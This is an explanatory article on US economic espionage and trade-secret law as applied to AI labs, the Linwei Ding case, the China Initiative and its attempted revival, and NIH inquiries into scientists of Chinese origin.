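# AI espionage prosecutions and the politics of securing US AI labs against China

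## What the law punishes and what AI companies fear losing

Since 2024, US federal prosecutors have brought criminal cases over secrets taken from AI companies, and officials have described some of them as part of a contest with China. In the best-known case, a jury convicted Google software engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026. Politicians of both parties want the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI), to strengthen their security against Chinese spying. Asian American groups, scientists and some lawmakers respond that the Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, ruined innocent people and drove talent away.

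The main statute in the dispute is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which makes ordinary commercial theft and theft for a foreign state separate crimes. Section 1832 of title 18 of the US Code punishes theft of trade secrets, whether or not a foreigner is involved. Section 1831 punishes economic espionage, which means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of one.

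### What counts as a trade secret

Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), almost any financial, business, scientific or technical information, in any medium, can be a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Until 2016 the test was whether "the public" knew the information or could readily find it out. Congress then replaced "the public" with anyone who could obtain economic value from the information, so a training technique that every lab already uses is probably not a trade secret, even if nobody outside the labs has heard of it.

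Security measures can be "reasonable" without being airtight. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), a guide to the Act, cites a case about Goodyear's tyre-making machines in which an appeals court accepted a fence, a security checkpoint, confidentiality agreements and a ban on photographs as reasonable. A company does not have to withhold information that its engineers need for their work.

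Separating a company's secrets from an employee's skill is harder. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, publishes model jury instructions. Under its *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, facts an employee has merely memorised may be trade secrets, but the "personal skills, talents, or abilities" the employee develops on the job are not. AI researchers are valuable to a new employer largely because they know what works and what has already failed, and that knowledge can count as either a secret or a skill. In its manual, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department acknowledges this difficulty and recommends that prosecutors get tangible evidence of copying where they can.

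### The two offences side by side

Both offences cover the same acts: stealing a trade secret, copying, downloading or sending it without authorisation, or receiving it in the knowledge that someone stole it. Attempt and conspiracy carry the same maximum penalties as the completed crime. The differences, as they appear in the U.S. Code's *§ 1831. Economic espionage* and the neighbouring § 1832, are these:

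| | Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) | Economic espionage (§ 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended beneficiary | Anyone other than the owner, including the thief | A foreign government, or a body or agent of one |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any kind, including strategic or reputational |
| State of mind about the benefit | Intent | Intent or knowledge |
| Injury to the owner | The thief must intend it or know it will follow | Not an element |
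| Link to commerce | A product or service used, or intended for use, in interstate or foreign commerce | Not an element |
| Longest prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
| Largest standard fine for a person | $250,000 | $5 million |
| Largest standard fine for an organisation | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

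Fines can go higher still, to twice the gain or loss that the crime caused.

Economic espionage is easier to prove than trade secret theft in every respect except the beneficiary. Prosecutors need not show an economic motive, an injury to the owner or a connection with commerce, but they must tie the beneficiary to a foreign government. Not every foreign entity qualifies, though the Congressional Research Service remarks that a casual reader might suppose so. A "foreign instrumentality" is an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates, and a "foreign agent" is an officer, employee, proxy or representative of such a government. A privately owned company in Shenzhen is neither, unless the evidence ties it to the state.

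The law is less settled on how involved a foreign government must be in the theft. The commentary to the Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)* reserves that instruction for cases with evidence of "foreign government sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity". Judge Vince Chhabria, who presided over Ding's case, read the statute more broadly in 2025. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025), he held that a foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft, but that intending to benefit China as a country, rather than its government, would not be enough.

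Courts also disagree about how much a defendant must have known. The Justice Department maintains that defendants need only have known that the information was proprietary and that they had no permission to take it. Some judges have required proof that the defendant knew the information had the general attributes of a trade secret.

In 2012 an appeals court held that the commerce requirement in § 1832, as then worded, covered only secrets tied to a product that the owner sold or meant to sell. That gap would have mattered to AI companies, because frontier labs never sell much of what they guard, such as their training software. Congress rewrote the clause that December to cover any product or service "used in" commerce.

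### One engineer and three recipients

Suppose an engineer at an American AI company copies the design documents for a data-centre chip into her personal cloud account. The documents are trade secrets because the company restricts them to the chip team, whose members have all signed confidentiality agreements, and because no competitor knows what is in them.

If she means to take them to a US rival that has offered her a job, she has committed theft of trade secrets and faces up to ten years in prison on each count.

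If the recipient were instead a private start-up in Hangzhou whose founders had promised her shares, the crime would still be theft of trade secrets, with the same ten-year maximum. To charge economic espionage, prosecutors would also need to prove, for example, that the Chinese state substantially controlled or sponsored the start-up and that she knew it, or that she expected the firm to pass the designs to a ministry. Whether a small stake held by a city investment fund would be enough is open to argument, because the definition requires the state to "substantially" control or sponsor the firm.

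In the last version, she plans to give the designs to a computing institute run by a Chinese ministry. This is economic espionage, which carries up to fifteen years in prison per count. She is guilty even if the FBI stops her at the airport before she delivers the files, because she need only have intended or foreseen that the institute would benefit. She is also guilty even if she wanted no money for the files.

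The cases differ only in her intention, or her knowledge of who stands to gain, since the documents, the copying and the risk to her employer are the same in each. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* observes that evidence on this point usually consists of communications, payments or a documented relationship with the foreign government. Prosecutors can guard against a failure of proof by charging both espionage and theft over the same documents, as they did with Ding. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August 2026 for lack of evidence about the Chinese government but let the theft convictions stand.

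### What there is to steal, and who could take it

A frontier lab's most compact valuable asset is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone who copies them and has enough computing hardware can run the model without paying for the research or training. The research organisation RAND likens them to a developer's "crown jewels". RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identifies 38 distinct ways to attack them and considers thieves ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations.

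*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes training methods as the capacity to build frontier AI, and weights as the capacity to use one instance of it. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A stolen method can therefore replace a lot of hardware, but only for a thief who has the computers, data and engineers to apply it. Methods are also hard to protect. Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but methods are found in code, internal documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of the most valuable can be explained in a few sentences. Participants in the study's workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard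 phone call.

Designs for chips and data centres are bulkier, and they were the subject of the only AI espionage trial so far. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026), the jury found that Ding had stolen details of Google's custom processors, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Such material also has natural buyers outside China. Reuters notes that Google meant some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft. The statutory definition of a trade secret also covers financial and business information, so a lab's launch schedule or the terms on which it buys chips could qualify.

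An insider already has authorised access and may need only a personal cloud account to steal secrets. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated two routes as highly feasible for every class of adversary, from amateurs to leading states: human intelligence work, and weaknesses in a company's own staff and procedures. Part of this risk is not criminal. An employee who leaks a secret by saying too much at a conference has not stolen it, because § 1832 requires an intent to convert it to someone's benefit.

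Prosecutors can add charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when a hacker breaks in from outside. The Economic Espionage Act applies to foreigners abroad if any act that furthers the theft takes place in the United States. But an engineer who lives in California is much easier to arrest than a hacker in another country, so the people prosecuted are a poor sample of those who steal.

Through distillation, a customer can reproduce some of a model's abilities without entering the company's systems, by sending the model large numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Whether this is theft is doubtful, because the U.S. Code excludes reverse engineering from its list of improper means of acquiring a trade secret.

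### Talent programmes

Much of the evidence about insiders and the Chinese state concerns talent programmes, through which Chinese national or local governments recruit experts from abroad with money, posts or support. The most familiar is Thousand Talents. Guidance to universities from US counterintelligence agencies and the FBI, announced in ODNI's *NCSC and Partners Issue New Guidance to Help U.S. Colleges and Universities* (2025), acknowledges that participation "is not illegal". According to Export Compliance Daily's *US Warns of Rising Export Control Risks for Academia, Researchers* (2025), the guidance also warns that the programmes frequently involve unauthorised transfers of research and leave people with conflicting duties to two employers. It adds that some participants have pleaded guilty to, or been convicted of, crimes related to trade-secret theft.

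Congress tried in 2022 to separate the harmful programmes from the rest. The law it passed, which appears in the U.S. Code beside *§ 19235. Person or entity of concern prohibition*, defines a "malign" programme by what it demands in return for its rewards and by who sponsors it. These demands include handing over an American institution's intellectual property without permission, recruiting other researchers, and hiding one's membership from an employer or funder. The sponsor must be China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or another country of concern, an entity based in one, or an institution or programme on a US government list. These rules concern federally funded research and do not make it a crime for an engineer at a private company to apply to a Chinese city for a grant.

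Prosecutors also value such an application as evidence of intent. Economic espionage requires proof of what a person intended or knew about a foreign government, which people rarely write down. An applicant to a talent programme, however, must explain to a government body what they will do for the country. Prosecutors showed Ding's jury his application to a Shanghai scheme. But anyone who wants a grant has good reason to flatter the people awarding it, which weakens this evidence. In an order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria concluded that the evidence showed at most a late-formed intent to "make money off the Chinese government".

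Some recruiters hide the state's involvement entirely. The 2025 guidance describes a South Korean consulting firm, a front for China's army, that offered American semiconductor experts more than $300 an hour to work for unnamed clients. An expert who believed the firm's story could do real damage without having the knowledge that § 1831 requires.

### Two claims in conflict

To people who want tougher enforcement, cases like these show why the law's distinction between a Chinese company and the Chinese state is falsely reassuring. The Washington think tank ITIF (2025) argues that Beijing coordinates both state agencies and nominally private firms to take US technology, that insiders are the most damaging route, and that the government should prevent thefts instead of investigating them afterwards. On this view, an engineer who sells to a Hangzhou start-up may do as much harm as one who sells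 to a ministry. In the 2025 guidance, the agencies wrote, "No nation has targeted Western research, science, and technology as aggressively as China," and listed AI among the fields in which Beijing is seeking recruits.

Critics of the prosecutions can accept all of this and still object that the response treats people of Chinese origin as suspects. Neither § 1831 nor § 1832 mentions a defendant's origin, so their objection is to how investigators choose whom to investigate. To prove economic espionage, agents search for ties to China, such as trips, former colleagues, university posts and grant applications. Researchers who were born or trained there have many more such ties than others, nearly all of them innocent, so a search that starts from ties will repeatedly lead to them. The warning signs in the 2025 guidance do little to narrow the search, since they include working odd hours, which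 is common among staff at any AI lab.

Congress was aware of this objection in 2022. The statute that defines malign talent programmes also requires that research-security policies not "target, stigmatize, or discriminate" on the basis of race, ethnicity or national origin. That requirement binds the federal agencies that fund research, but not the FBI when it chooses suspects or private labs when they decide whom to hire and trust.

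## The China Initiative, 2018–2022, and the attempts to restore it

The complaint that investigators pick suspects by their ties to China grew mainly out of the China Initiative. The Justice Department launched the programme on 1 November 2018 and put its National Security Division in charge, according to *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative* (2022), a client note by the law firm Skadden. The programme aimed to "identify and prosecute those engaged in trade secret theft, hacking, and economic espionage", protect critical infrastructure from risky foreign investment and compromised supply chains, and counter covert Chinese attempts to influence the American public. It also reached into universities, with a strategy against "non-traditional collectors", people who are not professional spies but pass technology to China from laboratories and campuses.

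The case for a programme about a single country rested on two figures. About 80% of the department's economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and about 60% of its trade secret cases had some link to China. Both figures describe what prosecutors chose to charge, so they are a poor guide to how much theft occurs or who commits it. Politicians often describe these allegations as fact. In a House debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act of 2024* (2024), Representative Ben Cline, a Virginia Republican, said the 80% were cases that "involved theft" by the Chinese government or its agents.

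### From spying to grant forms

Federal agencies that fund research ask applicants to list their other positions and sources of funding. A scientist who leaves out a position at a Chinese university may face charges of making a false statement, or of wire fraud if the omission helped win a grant. Wire fraud carries a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison, longer than the maximum for economic espionage.

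Cases over omissions on disclosure forms are easier to start than espionage cases. Prosecutors need a form with a missing entry and evidence about what the scientist knew, but they do not need to show that a secret was stolen or that the scientist had a link to a foreign government. They must still prove that the omission was deliberate and that it was material, meaning that it could have influenced the agency's decision, and both are hard to prove.

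Over time, a growing number of the programme's cases concerned false statements and missing disclosures by academics, as 24 Democratic members of Congress complained in a letter from the Office of Rep. Chu (2025). They added that prosecutors had brought criminal charges in every case, instead of civil penalties or administrative remedies, and that the Justice Department had never formally explained how it decided which cases belonged to the Initiative. Andrew Lelling, who prosecuted several of the cases as US Attorney in Massachusetts, later conceded that the programme "lost its focus", as quoted by the Asian American Scholar Forum (2025), which represents scientists.

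There is a serious argument for policing these forms, because a funder cannot judge a conflict of interest it does not know about, and some talent programmes have required members to hide their contracts. In December 2021 a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese origin, of lying to federal authorities about his part in Thousand Talents and of tax offences over income from a university in Wuhan. But Lieber lied about a paid contract he knew he had signed, whereas many of the other cases depended on whether a form had asked for the information at all.

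### Scientists whose cases collapsed

Chinese American scientists had reason to be wary before 2018. In October 2014 federal agents arrested Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the National Weather Service in Ohio, over her access to a government database of dams and her contact with a Chinese official. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following March, shortly before her trial. In May 2015 the FBI arrested Xi Xiaoxing, who chaired the physics department at Temple University in Philadelphia, because agents believed he had emailed colleagues in China the design of a "pocket heater", a device for making superconducting films. Prosecutors dropped that case too after physicists, including one of the device's inventors, explained that the emails described something else.

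The investigation of Xi went badly wrong because nobody on it understood the documents. The Initiative's best-known failures came instead from cases that were mainly about what a scientist had to disclose, and to whom.

Agents arrested Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, on 27 February 2020, and prosecutors accused him of wire fraud and false statements. They alleged that he had hidden a part-time post at Beijing University of Technology to get money from NASA, which cannot legally fund joint work with China. At the trial in June 2021, an FBI agent admitted using false information to put Hu on the no-fly list. The jury could not agree on a verdict. Prosecutors sought a second trial, but on 9 September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu on every count, ruling that the evidence could not support a guilty verdict. According to NextShark's *House drops effort to revive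 China Initiative*, prosecutors could not show that Hu had misled NASA. The agency had also received the research it paid for.

In January 2021 FBI agents raided the home of Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and arrested him for grant fraud. Officials questioned his loyalty at a press conference, citing about $19 million from a university in Shenzhen, which MIT said had gone to the institute, not to Chen. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, before trial. According to Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance* (2022), they admitted that they could no longer meet their burden of proof. Officials at the Department of Energy, which had funded Chen, had told them that its rules at the time did not require the disclosures in question. Chen said that he and his family had endured "a living hell"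 for 371 days.

Both cases failed for substantive reasons. To acquit Hu, the judge had to read the evidence in the way most favourable to the prosecution, and still found no proof of intent to defraud. In the other case, dropping the charges was not a finding of innocence, but an applicant commits no fraud by leaving out information the agency did not ask for. Prosecutors did not allege in either case that the professor had stolen a secret or worked as a Chinese agent.

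### A conviction that held

The case against Xu Yanjun had what these cases lacked. Xu worked in Jiangsu province as an officer of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. He used false names and the cover of a scientific association to invite foreign aviation experts to China for paid talks. In 2017 an engineer from GE Aviation, which makes jet engines, gave such a talk in Nanjing. Xu then began asking him for details of the company's composite fan blades and their casing, which rivals had not managed to copy.

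By then the FBI was watching, and with GE's help its agents had the engineer keep corresponding with Xu. Xu asked the engineer for a list of the files on his work laptop and arranged to meet him in Europe. Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018, and Belgium extradited him that October, a few weeks before the Initiative began. The Justice Department later listed the case among the programme's results. In November 2021 a jury in Cincinnati convicted him of attempted economic espionage, attempted theft of trade secrets and two conspiracies. The judge sentenced him to 20 years, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in August 2024. The United States released him in a prisoner exchange that November.

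The foreign beneficiary, the hardest element of § 1831 to prove, was not in dispute here because the man asking for the files was a state officer. Investigators began with an approach by a foreign intelligence service, which shows that they do not have to begin with someone's origins. The engineer who had travelled to Nanjing became their witness.

In April 2021 a Tennessee jury also convicted Shannon You, a chemist who had worked for Coca-Cola, of economic espionage for taking formulas for the coatings inside drinks cans. She had planned to use them in a Chinese company and had applied for talent-programme money to support it.

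### Olsen's reasons for ending it

On 23 February 2022, about five weeks after the case against Gang Chen collapsed, Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, announced the end of the Initiative. He had begun a review soon after taking office the previous November. Roll Call's *Justice Department expands effort to tackle tech enabled threats* (2022) connects the decision to the department's defeats in court. Olsen did not mention those defeats in his speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (2022), but he did refer to growing concern about "certain research grant fraud cases".

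Olsen's reasons concerned both justice and security. Civil rights groups had told the department that the programme fuelled a story of intolerance at a time of rising hate crime against Asian Americans. Scientists had told it that the prosecutions were frightening researchers and damaging American science. Olsen accepted that grouping the cases under one country's name had "helped give rise to a harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He argued that this perception did practical harm by alienating the communities that Beijing targets as victims. He also thought a programme focused on one country was too narrow when Russia, Iran and North Korea were becoming more aggressive.

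Olsen believed that "genuine national security concerns" had driven the department's actions, and he did not say that prosecutors had been biased. His review, which he described as forward-looking, asked whether the framework still served the department's needs. In the 2024 debate, the Texas Republican Lance Gooden told the House that the review had found that "not a single case was handled or considered with bias or prejudice", a much stronger claim than anything in Olsen's speech. Critics also had reason to be dissatisfied, because a new name would fix only a problem of perception. If prosecutors had in fact used a lower standard, someone needed to review the old cases.

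Olsen changed how the department would handle academics. The National Security Division would supervise those cases and weigh the evidence of intent and materiality, and the link to national or economic security, before deciding whether a civil or administrative remedy was enough. Scientists who voluntarily corrected past omissions could normally expect to avoid prosecution. These tests would probably have stopped the cases against Hu and Gang Chen before either was arrested. They do not protect anyone who copies an employer's confidential files, as a jury later found Linwei Ding had done at Google.

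### What the case counts contain

The Justice Department never published full data, so the best-known count came from journalists. For *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (2021), Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review built a database from court records and the department's web page and press releases. They found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, while 23 concerned what the reporters called research integrity, mostly undisclosed ties to China. Two days after the reporters asked for comment, the department removed 39 defendants from its web page, including some whose cases had failed.

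The conviction rate of a quarter makes the programme look weaker than it was, because it counts as failures the many cases still open in 2021 and the many defendants who were hackers or officials in China, whom no American court is likely to try. The 90% figure is unsurprising in a programme defined by a connection to China, since Chinese intelligence officers are almost all Chinese. The split between types of case is more revealing. The programme was announced as a campaign against stolen secrets, but it brought more cases about research disclosure than cases under the statute that punishes theft of secrets.

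Members of Congress have given much rougher figures. In the 2024 debate Gooden put the Initiative's total at eight convictions, without saying which offences he was counting, and claimed that only two had followed in the two years after it ended. Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, said that the programme had produced no convictions related to economic espionage or trade secrets, but the verdicts against Xu and You show that he was wrong. Marc Veasey told the House that nobody had even been charged with spying, which is true only if spying excludes the case of Xu, an intelligence officer caught trying to obtain jet-engine designs.

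### What unequal outcomes can prove

The most careful argument about profiling comes from legal scholar Andrew Chongseh Kim's *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), which examined court records of 136 Economic Espionage Act cases brought between 1997 and 2015 against 187 individual defendants and classified the defendants' ethnicity by their names. Because the Act applies to thieves of any origin, its cases allow a comparison between ethnic groups that the Initiative's cases do not.

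Kim found that people of Chinese heritage made up 17% of defendants up to 2008 and 52% from 2009 onwards. About one in five defendants of Asian heritage was never convicted of espionage or any other serious crime, roughly twice the rate for other defendants. Those who were convicted received sentences about twice as long, on average, as other convicted defendants. In 2021 Kim extended the data to 2020 in a study for the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, covering 190 cases and 276 defendants. The gap in sentences remained. The study suggested that as many as one in three Asian American defendants might have been falsely accused. It also found that the Justice Department had issued press releases about 80% of defendants with Asian names and 51% of those with Western names.

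The rise from 17% to 52% cannot by itself establish bias, because nobody knows how many people in each group steal secrets. A workforce of 100,000 researchers of Chinese origin and 900,000 others might have 20 thieves in each group. If investigators caught all 40 and accused nobody else, enforcement would be fair, and half the defendants would be of Chinese origin even though that group makes up a tenth of the workforce. If the two groups instead stole at the same rate, there might be 4 thieves in the first and 36 in the second. If investigators watched the first group closely enough to catch all 4 but caught only 4 of the 36 others, half the defendants would again be of Chinese origin, this time because of unequal scrutiny.

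Even in the fair version of the example, in which researchers of Chinese origin are nine times as likely as others to be thieves, 99,980 out of 100,000 of them are innocent. A real difference in offending would explain a difference in prosecutions, but a person's origin still wouldn't be a useful clue to whether that person is a thief.

Kim's comparison of outcomes avoids part of the difficulty because it covers only people whom prosecutors had already charged. If prosecutors accept weaker evidence against one group, more of the cases against that group should fail, and Kim found that more did. But failure rates can differ even when prosecutors apply the same standard to both groups. Suppose prosecutors charge anyone they have at least a 60% chance of convicting. In one group, half the cases have a 95% chance of success and half have a 65% chance, so courts will convict about 80% of the defendants.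 In the other group, four-fifths of the cases have a 95% chance and the rest have a 65% chance, so courts will convict about 89%. Thefts that involve a foreign country may be harder to prove because some of the witnesses and documents are abroad.

There are other reasons for caution. Names are an imperfect guide to ethnicity, and with fewer than 200 defendants over almost two decades, a handful of cases can change the percentages. A defendant who is not convicted may still be guilty. Longer sentences may partly reflect the federal sentencing guidelines, which recommend heavier punishment when a thief intends to send a secret abroad or benefit a foreign government. A foreign connection also makes a case more newsworthy, which may partly explain the difference in press releases.

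So Kim's numbers justify suspicion about how prosecutors chose their cases, but settling the question requires the case files. The public files strengthen that suspicion for cases like Hu's, in which an agent admitted relying on false information, and Gang Chen's, in which prosecutors learned after his arrest what the funding agency's rules had been. This evidence does not depend on any assumption about how common theft is, but it has little bearing on prosecutions like Xu's, in which the government caught an intelligence officer asking for secrets.

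### The case for a dedicated programme

Gooden, who has sponsored the bills to revive the Initiative, answers the charge of profiling by pointing to how Beijing recruits. He told the House that foreign governments tend to recruit people of their own origin, "and that is especially so with the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. Evidence from Xu's network supports his claim. Ji Chaoqun, a student in Chicago, bought background reports for Xu's service on eight possible recruits in the United States, all originally from China or Taiwan. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Chinese agent. If spies select by origin, even honest investigators will encounter a disproportionate number of people of that origin. Gooden added that Chinese Americans suffer most from Beijing's harassment, and that a programme aimed at the party would protect them.

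There is little serious doubt that the theft is extensive. In the speech closing the Initiative, Olsen described agents of the Chinese government stealing semiconductor technology and specially developed seeds, and a hacking campaign through Microsoft's Exchange email software that had thousands of victims worldwide. He endorsed the FBI director's view that the threat was "more brazen" and "more damaging" than ever. Estimates of the cost are much less reliable. Gooden told the House that trade theft costs the economy more than half a trillion dollars a year, most of it because of China, while Cline, minutes later, attributed about $500 billion to China alone.

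Supporters also think that a named programme guards against neglect. Cline said that the department had opened no new economic espionage cases in 2022, and Gooden complained that Congress could no longer check whether anybody was working on the problem. These are fair arguments for reporting requirements and money, but weaker evidence that the old programme worked, because one year's new cases are few and may reflect investigations that began long before. The 24 Democrats replied in their letter that ending the Initiative had not hampered work against Chinese espionage, which continued under the broader strategy, but they gave no count of cases.

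### Attempts to bring it back

The House passed Gooden's bill in September 2024 by 237 votes to 180. The majority consisted of 214 Republicans and 23 Democrats, and most of those Democrats represented competitive districts (McKenzie 2024, *House Pushes to Resurrect China Initiative*, American Institute of Physics). The bill would have created a "CCP Initiative" with much the same aims as the China Initiative. Jerrold Nadler, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, called it a rehash of a failed programme. Judy Chu, a California Democrat who chaired the Congressional Asian Pacific American Caucus, called the original "the new McCarthyism". The Biden White House opposed the bill for the reason Olsen had given, the risk of a perceived double standard, and the Democratic Senate did not take it up. House leaders had passed it in a package of 25 bills about China two months before an election.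 Media reports at the time explained the package as a way to look tougher than the Democrats.

House Republicans also tried to restore the Initiative through the reports that committees attach to annual spending bills. These reports contain instructions that are not law but that agencies normally follow. Republicans had tried this twice before, and Congress had left the language out of the final bills both times. They tried again for fiscal 2026, with a Republican president and Republican majorities in both chambers. The draft report called the Initiative's closure "deeply irresponsible" and ordered the National Security Division to set up an office against Chinese espionage and influence in business, research institutions and universities. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee advanced the package by 34 to 28. The committee's chairman, Tom Cole of Oklahoma, defended the instruction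 as necessary to counter Chinese theft of technology.

Opponents had organised before the vote. Eighty-two organisations signed the Asian American Scholar Forum's letter of 9 September, including Asian American groups, the American Civil Liberties Union, the American Federation of Teachers and the Union of Concerned Scientists. They accepted that there were "legitimate concerns" about the Chinese government but argued that the Initiative had treated ordinary academic work as suspect and diverted investigators from real espionage. They also cited a survey in which many scientists of Chinese descent said they were afraid to apply for federal grants. Chu and her 23 colleagues wrote to the same committee on the same day, and more than 1,000 researchers joined the opposition.

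The final text contained no order to restore the Initiative. The bill passed the House on 8 January 2026 and the Senate a week later, and became law on 23 January, according to LegiList's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026). In Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* (2026), Gang Chen welcomed the removal as "an important step" but "not the end". NextShark also credits the campaign. The campaign's effect is hard to judge, because spending bills usually need 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore some Democratic support, whatever outside groups do.

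The House Appropriations Committee did not repeat the attempt for fiscal 2027. It approved its bill on 13 May 2026 by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*, 2026). The accompanying *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Report* says the committee is "alarmed" by Chinese economic espionage and tells the National Security Division to use "all available resources" against it, but does not name the China Initiative or ask for a new office. It recommends $121 million for the division, $3.8 million more than the year before.

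Gooden introduced a new version of his bill in February 2025, and the House Judiciary Committee approved it in amended form on 26 March 2026 by 14 votes to 9 (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*). All 14 of its sponsors were Republicans. By 15 June the bill was on the House calendar, ready for a floor vote.

The amended text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2026), would set up the CCP Initiative for six years, keep it separate from the department's work on other hostile states and reserve money for it. The initiative would prioritise prosecuting trade secret theft, hacking and economic espionage by people and entities based in China or by their agents. The attorney general would have to report every year on the programme's progress and on how China uses artificial intelligence to steal secrets.

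The bill's text targets conduct, and Gooden calls it neutral as to race and nationality. It defines a "non-traditional collector" as someone who gathers sensitive information for a foreign government or its agents, which would not include a professor who simply forgot to disclose an affiliation. But it also orders an enforcement strategy for researchers who transfer technology to any individual or entity in China "contrary to United States interests". The bill does not define that phrase, which could cover lawful collaboration. It also lacks a safeguard against ethnic targeting like the one in the 2022 research-security law. The annual report would not have to state how many cases ended in acquittal or dismissal, the information that was missing from the first Initiative.

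Some defence lawyers think the China Initiative has returned in substance. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, told an Asian American Scholar Forum panel in June 2026 that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". In *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth 2026), he described a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers linked to China, including home searches and questioning at the border, and said that most of the investigations had not led to charges. Clay Zhu, a California lawyer on the same panel, said that the authorities had moved from criminal prosecution to civil enforcement, which attracts less attention. Both men represent one side, and their caseloads are not a statistical sample. If they are right, outsiders will find the new campaign harder to assess than the old one, because investigations that never reach court produce no acquittals to count.

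Some cases have reached court. *Trump's crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026) describes the case of Youhuang Xiang, a biologist at Indiana University. Agents arrested him at Chicago's O'Hare airport in November 2025 and accused him of smuggling E. coli samples and hiding his membership of the Chinese Communist Party. After four months in detention, Xiang pleaded guilty to smuggling, and the government deported him. The offence he admitted involved physical material, unlike the frauds alleged against Hu and Gang Chen, but he was not convicted of espionage or stealing a trade secret. At a House hearing on economic espionage two days after the panel, Democrats warned against treating Asian Americans as suspects. Greg Stanton of Arizona also criticised the administration for dismantling federal offices that had tracked foreign influence.

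## What the investigations did to scientists of Chinese origin

Most of the American academics investigated for ties to China had to answer to their own universities rather than to prosecutors. The universities were acting on emails from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. The NIH inquiries were separate from the China Initiative, though critics often treat them as part of it. The two began at about the same time, but NIH used its own staff and penalties, and it was still opening cases in 2026.

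### How the NIH inquiries worked

NIH had long encouraged work with China. According to Defense One's *The Trump Administration Drove Him Back to China* (2020), it became concerned in 2016, after the FBI told it about a faculty member at the MD Anderson cancer centre in Texas. In August 2018 its director, Francis Collins, wrote an open letter urging universities to look for undisclosed foreign funding. NIH then emailed some 100 institutions about particular scientists. *Pall of Suspicion* (Mervis, 2023) explains that NIH most often alleged that a researcher was using part of a grant for work in China through an undeclared Chinese affiliation.

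The university then had to investigate its own professor, without a public trial or a judge who could order an acquittal. The Washington Times (2021) reported that Michael Lauer, who ran NIH's grants to outside researchers, argued that universities were "ultimately responsible" because NIH awards grants to institutions, not individuals. Lauer defended the secrecy as a protection for the scientists' privacy, and universities refused to discuss what they considered personnel matters.

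*Fifty-four scientists have lost their jobs as a result of NIH probe* (Mervis, 2020) reports that 54 of the 189 scientists under investigation had resigned or been fired by June 2020. By early 2023, the count had risen to 103 of 246. *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) gives NIH's latest figures, which run to 12 June 2026. By then, NIH had received allegations about 721 scientists since 2017 and had contacted institutions about 273 of them. Of those 273, 122 had resigned or lost their jobs, and their institutions had excluded another 57 from NIH grants. Only three had been convicted of a crime, including the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber.

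NIH identified at least one serious violation in 236 of the 273 cases, by which it means an undisclosed grant, talent-programme award, patent, shareholding or other financial conflict. It found no violation in only 10. The government recovered, or reached agreement to recover, $39.6 million. The FBI's tips look particularly well founded, because 49 of the 53 cases that began with one involved an undisclosed talent award. These figures count against the argument that the inquiries mostly pursued people who had followed the rules.

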